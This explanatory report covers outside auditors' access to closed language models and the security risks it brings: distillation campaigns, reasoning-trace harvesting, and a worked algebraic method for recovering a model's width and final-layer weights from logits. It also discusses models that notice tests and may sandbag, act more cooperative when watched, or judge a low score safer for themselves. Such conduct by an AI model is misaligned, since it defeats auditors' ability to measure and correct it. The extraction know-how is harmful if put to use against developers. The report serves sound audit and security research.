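# Access for AI Auditors and the Security Risks It Creates

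## What auditors ask to see, and why developers hesitate

The companies that train the most capable language models mostly keep them closed. Anyone can send text to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and read the replies, but the models themselves stay on the companies' machines. An AI auditor, often called an "external evaluator" in the literature, is a person or organisation outside the developer (the company that trained and holds the model) who tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims. Auditors want more access than the public gets. They ask to see the model's probabilities, question it with its safeguards off, watch the numbers inside it as it works, and sometimes train it further. Nearly all of this access would also help someone who wanted to steal the model or put it to harmful use, so deciding what an auditor may see is also a security decision.

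An audit from early 2026 showed the limits of questioning a model from outside. Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates models for safety risks, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release for misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims that the developer did not intend. Apollo found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment either way without substantial further experiments (quoted in gentic.news, *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*). The model's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model and its tests, also covers "evaluation awareness" (Anthropic, 2026). O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses the term for a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it, which may lead it to underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or to act more cooperative than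 it is.

More questions would not help auditors distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Both give the same reassuring answer, so the answer barely shifts the odds between them, and a thousand more like it shift them no further. It would not be reassuring if a model never mentioned being tested, either. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, observes that such remarks should peak when a model is capable enough to notice the test but not yet capable enough to avoid mentioning it.

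The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) met the same gap from another side. It reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It still judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it asked for a deeper look at evaluation awareness. By May 2026 Apollo Research was arguing that outside testers need to see inside the model, because a model can notice a test without writing so. (Apollo tests models for a living and has a stake in that conclusion. The logical point stands without Apollo.)

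### How a model gets from text to the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The weights stay the same for every input, but the activations exist only while the model processes a particular one.

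After the last layer comes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A lower temperature gives the top-scoring token a larger share of the probability. If three possible tokens score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The software then draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

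Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities. In the example at temperature 1, they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and the gaps between them equal the gaps between the raw scores. Log-probabilities therefore reveal the result of the model's last internal step, except for one added constant. They count as a partial view of the model's internals, even though they look like harmless statistics.

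A gradient measures how fast, and in which direction, an output changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. During training, the developer computes the gradient of an error measure (the loss) with respect to every weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An auditor can instead compute a gradient with respect to the input to learn which change to a prompt would push the model most strongly towards an answer it should refuse. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights or adds small trained parts to the model. Developers use it to train models to refuse harmful requests, but other people can remove that behaviour with more fine-tuning.

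The weights matter most to a thief. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run the model on other machines, compute all its activations and gradients, and fine-tune it without the developer's oversight.

### Black, grey, white and outside the box

The usual terms for auditors' access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) listed what each kind of access includes.

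Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, but not the model's inside. In Charnock and colleagues' list, it still includes much that the public never gets: queries before release, checkpoints (copies of the model from earlier points in training), the raw reasoning a model writes before its answer, a helpful-only model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The scale measures how much of the model's inside an auditor can see, not how dangerous the access is. For example, a helpful-only model counts as black-box access, but a criminal would probably rather have one than a table of log-probabilities.

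Grey-box access gives auditors limited additional access to the model. Charnock and colleagues include log-probabilities and logits, control over how the model samples the next token, some activations, the classifiers' responses, and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning among the techniques that ordinary grey-box access does not allow, so two reports of "grey-box" audits may describe quite different work.

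White-box access lets an auditor see all of a model's activations and gradients and modify the model freely, including by fine-tuning it towards an objective the auditor writes. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly while the weights stay under the developer's control. This allows every white-box method on their list except copying the model, which is what a thief would want to do.

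Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, including training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI promised four outside assessors checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and talks with its staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Some safety questions can't be answered without this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes testing only the finished model, partly on the grounds that many risks depend on the procedures around it, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

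### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine depth of access with amount of information. They tie these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with at least 20 business days of testing at each level. The table shows what each level contains, and each includes everything in the one before it. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text, and scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

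| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; reasoning traces; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss; the classifiers themselves |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; the written specification of intended behaviour; domains covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer curated them; protections applied |
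| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configurations for tools and data access; settings such as temperature | Architecture of the scaffolding |
| Internal tests | The developer's assertions about its own runs | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | A list of them; their metrics, architecture and refusal logic | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety datasets, including adversarial prompts; rules on employees' access |

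The short labels (AL1 black-box with minimal information, AL2 grey-box with substantial information, AL3 white-box with comprehensive information) fit the contents only roughly. AL1 already includes the architecture and performance figures of the safety filters, which Charnock and colleagues class as "substantial" information elsewhere in the paper. AL2 adds nothing about training data, because they found no developer that had disclosed more than AL1 requires. Activations are grey-box in their general list but appear only at AL3. An auditor who reports "AL2" has therefore probably seen none of the model's internals beyond its log-probabilities.

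In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. That may already be out of date. ITPro reports that under the November agreements, researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, though neither company has published exactly what the researchers can access.

### From the GPT-3 interface to structured access

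These levels refine an idea from the start of the decade. At that time, the obvious choices for a developer with a powerful model were to publish it for anyone to download or to keep it private. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle course in which people use a system through an interface that the developer controls. The developer must limit what people do with the system and stop them from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

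Shevlane's companion post, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as its example. Researchers studied the model's truthfulness and biases by sending it inputs through an application programming interface, or API, without holding a copy. OpenAI could set rules, such as a ban on targeted political advertising, and cut off people who broke them. A developer who runs an interface can narrow or withdraw access after harm appears, but one who publishes the weights permanently gives up that power. Shevlane also asked how much of a model's inner workings a developer could expose before an attacker could steal the model, and suggested that researchers might submit code to run on the model and get back only the results. Much of the later engineering tries to make this possible.

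Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied what researchers would need from such an interface. They sorted access into four styles. Sampling covers prompts, outputs, probabilities and the choice of sampling algorithm. Fine-tuning covers any further training. Inspecting means observing parameters, activations or gradients, and modifying means changing them while the model runs. A fifth category, "meta", covers training data, checkpoints, families of related models and information about how the developer built them.

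To see which kinds of model access safety research used, one review collected papers published since 2020 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, added papers that cited them, and filtered for relevance, which left 66. In 32, the researchers or their organisation had built the model they studied. Another 22 used openly available models, and only six relied on an API alone, five of them evaluations of capability or safety. None of the 25 interpretability papers, which try to explain a model's inner functioning, relied on an API alone. Because the search started from developers' own publications, the count surely overstates how many safety researchers have inside access, so the differences between kinds of research are more informative than the totals.

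They also interviewed twelve researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took up. In 2023, researchers who ran evaluations were fairly content to send prompts and read the answers, though several expected to need more access as models improved. Interpretability researchers wanted far more; one said "you'd need everything".

Bucknall and Trager observe that researchers can work on a model's internals without seeing them, which matters for security. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, without viewing the activation values. Researchers can also run an ablation, which sets part of a model to zero to see how its behaviour changes, without viewing the values. Their interviewees disagreed about how much such work would reveal. One thought that an outsider could map where in a model things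 happen without learning any of the numbers, and another replied that even such a map would reveal the number and size of the model's components.

### The argument that black-box audits are insufficient

Casper and colleagues based an argument about audits on the researchers' discontent. They first point out that a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a tester who can only query the model must guess which ones matter. Some failures appear only on inputs that nobody would guess. A backdoor, for instance, is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

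Another limit of queries is that a single bad answer proves a failure exists, but no finite number of good answers proves that none does unless the tester adds assumptions. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's views. A black-box tester can collect conversations in which the model did not pander. A tester with access to the model's activations can try to train a classifier to tell from them whether the user sounded conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model is very unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a classifier may also fail because it is too simple to find the information, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

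Auditors say that a model's answers can be misleading. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw, and a model's explanation of its reasoning often does not match its actual reasoning.

The next argument is that access to a model's internals helps auditors find problems that queries can miss. Auditors can use gradients to search directly for inputs that cause failures, while many black-box attacks have to estimate those gradients from large numbers of queries. Changing activations directly can expose a failure that no one has found an input for, and fine-tuning can restore abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Experiments on openly available models have since confirmed parts of this. Casper and colleagues hold that the advantage remains even for a model that the public will only use as a black box, because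 the auditor's job is to find faults by whatever means. Documents and data also help auditors choose what to test and trace a fault to its cause.

The case for deeper access also depends on a final premise, that developers can contain the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that run white-box tests remotely, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and legal duties like those that bind financial auditors. This premise had the least support of any in 2024. They themselves said that designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once was an open research problem.

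They conclude that auditors should state what access they had, and that anyone who wants more scrutiny must grant more access. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by raising public trust without good reason.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it works on any kind of system, shows how the system would behave, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This need not contradict Casper and colleagues, since a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. Whether black-box access is enough depends on the question the auditor has to answer. If the question is whether a product treats two groups of applicants differently, querying the system can provide much of the evidence, because the question is about the outputs themselves. Querying fails on questions like the one Apollo faced, where the auditor wants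 to know what a model would do in circumstances that the test cannot reproduce.

### What developers fear

Developers' most obvious fear is theft. Anyone with a stolen copy of the weights could run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers. Theft can also be partial. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and internal dimensions, and that activations and gradients might let an auditor recover some internal parameters or even weights. Bucknall and Trager pointed out in 2023 that a rival can also cheaply train a model on the ordinary outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation.

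Developers also hesitate because of trade secrets, a concern that overlaps with security. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the architecture, model size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons: some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that developers regularly hire each other's researchers, so employees may be a greater source of leaks.

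Access can lead to misuse without any theft. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a dishonest auditor asking a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Even an honest auditor could lose notes on a filter's weak points.

Developers also have a reason to hesitate that they do not advertise. Casper and colleagues observe that a deep audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a developer's reputation and perhaps lead to legal liability. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that cites security is refusing access to avoid embarrassment.

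OpenAI and Anthropic have recently agreed to give outside auditors different levels of access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gives a METR team access close to that of its own staff and may ask for cuts to METR's reports only in narrow categories, including customer data and details of model architecture. The two companies have similar secrets to protect,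 so the security concern, though real, does not by itself determine how much access a developer gives. The agreements also show that *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, now goes too far in claiming that developers will not grant access to a model's internals for fear of exposing trade secrets.

### What an attacker knows, can touch and can do

People in these disputes use "risk" to mean an attacker's knowledge, access or abilities without separating the three. The attacker might be a corrupt auditor, a thief who breaks into an honest auditor's systems, or a rival company. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and its safeguards, and access is which parts of the system the attacker can query, read or change. Together they determine whether the attacker can copy the model, get forbidden answers out of it, or break its filters for others.

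Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, note that access to one component of a model may reveal information about another. For example, log-probabilities can reveal a model's dimensions. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little damage, while an interface that returns the product of certain weights and activations might let a person reconstruct parameters that the developer never shared. A rule that only forbids sharing weights can therefore block low-risk access and still allow access that exposes the weights.

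Suppose a developer asks an auditor to test the filters around a chatbot. The developer gives the auditor a temporary account on the helpful-only model and a description of how the filters work, both of which fall within AL1. Halfway through the test, a thief gets into the auditor's laptop.

A thief who takes over an auditor's account immediately gains access to a model that does not refuse. That access ends when the account does, and Charnock and colleagues list accounts that disable themselves among the standard precautions. While the account is open, the thief can get answers that the public product would withhold, but cannot copy the model, because the account never gave access to the weights. Afterwards, the thief still has the description of the filters, which stays useful until the developer changes them, but it gives only a somewhat better chance of getting past the filters on the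 public product.

An auditor of the same model could instead submit code that trains a probe on its activations and get back only an accuracy figure. This access reaches much deeper than the filter test's, so the probe ranks as the more intrusive audit on the black-, grey- and white-box scale. But a thief who stole the figure would learn almost nothing and could do nothing new, so theft is a greater danger in the filter test.

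Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm that an access arrangement adds to what attackers could already do without it. A stolen auditor account adds little if a freely downloadable model with its refusals removed would give the same answers, but if the audited model is far ahead of anything a thief could download, even the few weeks before the account expires may matter a great deal.

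## Model outputs: answers, probabilities and reasoning traces

Every audit starts with querying the model, which customers can already do. A run of good answers can't rule out a failure, but it lets auditors easily calculate an upper limit on how often the failure could occur.

Suppose the model misbehaves with probability p each time it answers a certain kind of prompt, and that its answers are independent of one another. The chance that the auditor sees the misbehaviour at least once in n answers is

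1 − (1 − p)^n

To make this chance 95%, the auditor needs about 3/p samples, or about 300,000 for a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Conversely, after 1,000 answers without a failure, auditors can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If a product answers a million such prompts a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

The calculation applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor sampled, and it assumes that somebody recognises the failure. 300,000 answers are too many for people to read, so the auditor needs software to grade them. If that software wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the auditor has to sort through about 300 false alarms to find the three or so real cases. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on commercial accounts may keep evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant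 result. An account without such limits would help auditors, but it would also be useful to a rival company.

### Ordinary answers as training data

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, calls distillation authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. A competitor who distils without permission gains abilities for a fraction of the cost of developing them, and needs only a large number of good answers from the teacher. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence institute RUSI, lists "Capability Reconstruction" separately from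 "Model Theft" among the security risks of outside testing. The distinction makes sense because a rival can reproduce much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the signs of a distillation campaign: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training a model. An auditor's search for a rare failure shares at least the volume and the repetition. Anthropic counted just over 150,000 exchanges in the campaign it attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, about half the number an auditor needs to catch a 1-in-100,000 behaviour. A developer who saw only the traffic would have trouble telling an audit from an attack without knowing who was asking.

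### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones while using less computing power. OpenAI then said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the letter, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories and described Chinese firms reaching its models through third-party routers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

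Anthropic followed on 23 February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories and claimed far larger numbers for some of them. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each laboratory, with a dash where it gave no count.

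| Laboratory | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
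| SenseTime | – | – |

The US government's science policy office also alleged in July that Moonshot had used training data from Claude to improve its model Kimi K3, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports.

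OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. When OpenAI looked further, it found over 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI said that nobody had broken into its systems. It linked a core group to Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to the same operation.

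The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote in February. Alibaba did not answer the state-run Global Times in June, after Anthropic first accused it in a letter. Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema* reports that Moonshot had given no public reply when the press covered OpenAI's charges. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a defence from Tian Feng, whom it presents as an industry expert. He argued that the whole industry uses distillation and that the American companies want to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later. Computer Weekly and Playtech also mention the countercharge that American developers trained their models on other people's work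 without permission. OpenAI calls its use of public material fair use, which publishers and authors dispute in court.

The counts come from the accusers' own logs, and the accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic, for example, uses the campaigns to argue for tighter export controls on chips. But it also describes how it traced accounts, for instance by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The claim that these laboratories harvested answers on a large scale therefore seems fairly well supported. It is much less clear how the harvested answers affected their models. Playtech points out that the agencies' accusations do not show how any particular model was made. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than a week before OpenAI's reported peak of 24 and 25 July, so the requests on those days cannot have helped to train the released version.

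For auditors' access, the routes these campaigns used matter more than the totals. Anthropic describes fake accounts, stolen credentials and companies that resell access, and none of the campaigns in its two reports ran through an outside auditor. But its February report lists security research programmes among the pathways that people most commonly exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, so a generous scheme for researchers can attract impostors. The September report adds that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Since there is a market for saved transcripts, an auditor's archive of several hundred thousand answers would be worth stealing even after the auditor's account had closed.

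The marginal risk of giving auditors a model's outputs depends on whether the model is already publicly available. A rival can get a public model's answers without an auditor. Before release, auditors may be among the few outsiders who can query the model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

### The probability of one exact string

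Log-probabilities can spare the auditor much of the sampling. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. With logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1, 2) + …

If a forbidden sentence has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 given the tokens before it, the whole sentence has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An auditor who can only sample needs 300,000 answers for a good chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor with log-probabilities can feed the sentence to the model and add up the five values of −2.30 to get −11.5, the natural logarithm of 1 in 100,000. This takes a single pass through the model, and would take no longer if the sentence had a probability of one in a trillion.

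Log-probabilities also greatly reduce the sampling needed to measure ordinary events. If a model gives a certain one-token answer with probability 0.24, an auditor needs about 7,000 samples to estimate that probability to within one percentage point, but can read it directly from the log-probability. Charnock and colleagues list this reduction in variance among the main reasons for grey-box access. The same precision helps someone distilling the model, because a student model can learn from the teacher's full probability distribution at each step instead of only the sampled token. The Frontier Model Forum notes that authorised distillation sometimes uses such access.

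The behaviours that worry auditors rarely come as one exact string. A model can threaten a user, or explain how to sabotage a machine, in an enormous number of ways, and the probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Suppose a threat has 20 places where the model could choose between two equally likely phrasings, which makes about a million wordings. If the threat as a whole has a probability of 1 in 100,000, each wording has a probability of about 1 in 100 billion. An auditor who computed the probability of only one wording would get a valid lower bound, but it would be about a million times smaller than the true probability and therefore useless.

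When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning, so it must also be summed over all the reasoning the model could write. The auditor can estimate this sum by sampling a few hundred reasoning traces, computing the answer's probability after each and taking the average. This works better than counting how often the answer appears, but it can miss a rare line of reasoning that leads to the bad answer.

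Importance sampling is a partial remedy. The auditor changes the model's instructions so that the behaviour becomes common, say 1 answer in 10, and collects examples. The auditor then weights each example by its probability under the normal instructions divided by its probability under the altered ones. The average weight across all sampled answers, counting those without the behaviour as zero, estimates the true rate. In good cases, a few thousand samples can replace several hundred thousand. The method fails when the altered instructions make the model word its answers differently from how it normally would, because the most likely real cases then never appear in the sample. It also requires log-probabilities for texts that the auditor supplies. OpenAI's public interface returned these until the company removed the option in 2023, so an auditor of a closed model has to ask for them.

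### How the scores give away the model's width

Developers have a reason to be careful with these numbers. The last step inside a language model multiplies a list of activations, h, by a table of weights, W, to get the score of every token in the vocabulary:

z = W h

The length of h is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and W has one row per token and one column per element of h. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, while widths are usually a few thousand. The scores, one per token, can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as h has elements.

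A toy model with five tokens and a width of 2 shows the consequence. An outsider gives it three prompts and sees the scores in the last three columns, but neither W nor h.

| Token | Row of W | Scores when h = (1, 2) | Scores when h = (3, 1) | Scores when h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
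| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The third column of scores equals twice the second minus the first, for every token. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns. The number of independent columns is called the rank of the table. Here it is 2, so the outsider learns that the model has a width of 2. In general, if Z is the table of scores from many prompts and H is the table of the corresponding activations, then Z = W H, and the rank of Z can't exceed the width. It equals the width once the outsider has used enough varied prompts, unless the columns of W are redundant.

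The outsider can also get most of W. The first two columns of scores, put side by side, form a table with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (1, −2). This is W multiplied by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix, which the outsider does not know. Relations between tokens survive the multiplication: row C is the sum of rows A and B in the true W, and it is in the copy too. No number of further queries of this kind can remove the uncertainty, because for any invertible matrix M,

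W h = (W M)(M⁻¹ h)

so a model with weights W M and activations M⁻¹ h would produce exactly the same scores.

This is only slightly harder when the interface returns log-probabilities. They differ from the scores by a constant that changes from prompt to prompt, but the outsider can remove it by subtracting one token's value from all the others.

### What researchers took from OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this piece of algebra into the first attack to extract precise information about the inside of commercial language models. They first checked the method on six openly available models. It gave the width exactly or within one in five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757, although the design says 768, and the researchers found that the model in fact uses only 757 dimensions. (With real numbers, rounding errors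 mean that the surplus directions are tiny instead of zero, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in size.)

Commercial interfaces did not hand out full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues showed that the two features together let a customer reconstruct the whole list over many queries. With OpenAI's permission they tried this on five of its models in early 2024:

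| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5 models. The estimates are for models whose last layer the researchers chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure. For ada and babbage, they recovered W, up to the unknown matrix, with an error below 0.0007, and deleted the data afterwards. Even the cheapest entry in the table took up to two million queries.

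The attack stole only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model of that period, the last layer holds about 2% of the weights (32,000 tokens times a width of 4,096, out of seven billion). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath, which are not linear, and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. However, a model's width often correlates with its total size, which developers like to keep secret. They also thought the stolen layer might make other attacks easier.

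OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper proposed several defences, such as refusing queries that combine score adjustments with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities altogether would not have been enough, because the researchers could also reconstruct scores from the model's token choices alone, at a higher cost.

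*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) sharpens the method, building on a refinement from the appendix to the 2024 paper. Many models rescale h to a fixed length at the end, which places all possible values of h on a sphere and all possible score lists on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid narrows the unknown matrix from any invertible one to an orthogonal one, which can only rotate or reflect. This cuts the unknown quantities from four to one in the toy model, and by about half in a large model. The paper also examines the layer below. Just as the surface of a ball is two-dimensional in three-dimensional space, the values of h may fill fewer dimensions than their span suggests, which would expose a narrow layer underneath. This is still information about the design and far from a copy of the weights.

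An auditor could find a model's width much more easily than the researchers did in 2024. With full score lists, which belong to level AL3, a little over 2,048 prompts were enough to find the width of an open model that is 2,048 dimensions wide. A developer who grants this access should assume that the auditor can work out the width. The developer could disguise it, as Carlini and colleagues did when they made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding small random components to the last layer. Or the developer could return only the total log-probability of the auditor's chosen text, which is all that the calculation for one exact string needs, though enough separate totals would eventually reveal the full list. A leaked width seems like a matter for a confidentiality agreement, because it gives a thief no new ability to do harm, unlike several things that count as shallower access.

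### Reading the model's reasoning

The raw reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is one of those things. The public usually sees a summary of it or nothing.

Auditors want the full text because an answer alone often doesn't explain a poor result. A model that fails a test of hacking skill may lack the skill, in which case the auditor should report a limit. But the trace may show that the model misread the task, gave up when a tool broke, declined to help, or decided that a low score would be safer for it. In those cases the test hasn't measured the model's limit. Charnock and colleagues write that access to the trace helps to distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from the true ceiling of a model's abilities, and to detect dangerous patterns of reasoning. The trace also helps an auditor spot a faulty test, which would otherwise make a capable model look safe.

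A reasoning trace that shows bad behavior is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If the model writes that it will hide something from the user, the auditor has a finding. The auditor learns less from a trace without such statements, because it can leave out what drove the answer, including the model's awareness that it was being tested, which worried Apollo.

Distillers want reasoning traces too. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, notes that reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop and that collected traces offer a shortcut. The answer to a hard mathematical problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model very little, while the trace contains hundreds of intermediate steps to imitate. According to Anthropic, the gains from copied reasoning also spread to subjects that the harvested conversations hardly touched, including biology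 and hacking, but the original model's safeguards do not carry over. That claim rests on Anthropic's own research, but if it holds, a developer can't make a set of traces safe by removing the dangerous topics.

Most of the large campaigns of 2026 targeted models' reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba sought the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI said the requests it traced in July were aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. "Stolen Thoughts", a paper covered by The Stack, showed that outsiders could obtain hidden reasoning through public interfaces. Developers have since tightened those interfaces. Anthropic had already replaced the raw reasoning text with a coded reference that only its own servers can look up. It now also has Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, and with Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, it restricted what new accounts can change in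 the conversation around the reasoning.

These measures protect the developer but make testing harder for independent testers who have only a public account. A summary may omit the remark an auditor is looking for, such as one that the task looks artificial. If the model under test writes the summary, the auditor also has to trust the model's judgement about what mattered. Auditors therefore need the raw traces, which come with AL1, while log-probabilities come only with AL2. That order is reasonable for auditors, because traces need no special tools and help with almost any test. But the events of 2026 suggest that a rival would pay more for traces than for log-probabilities.

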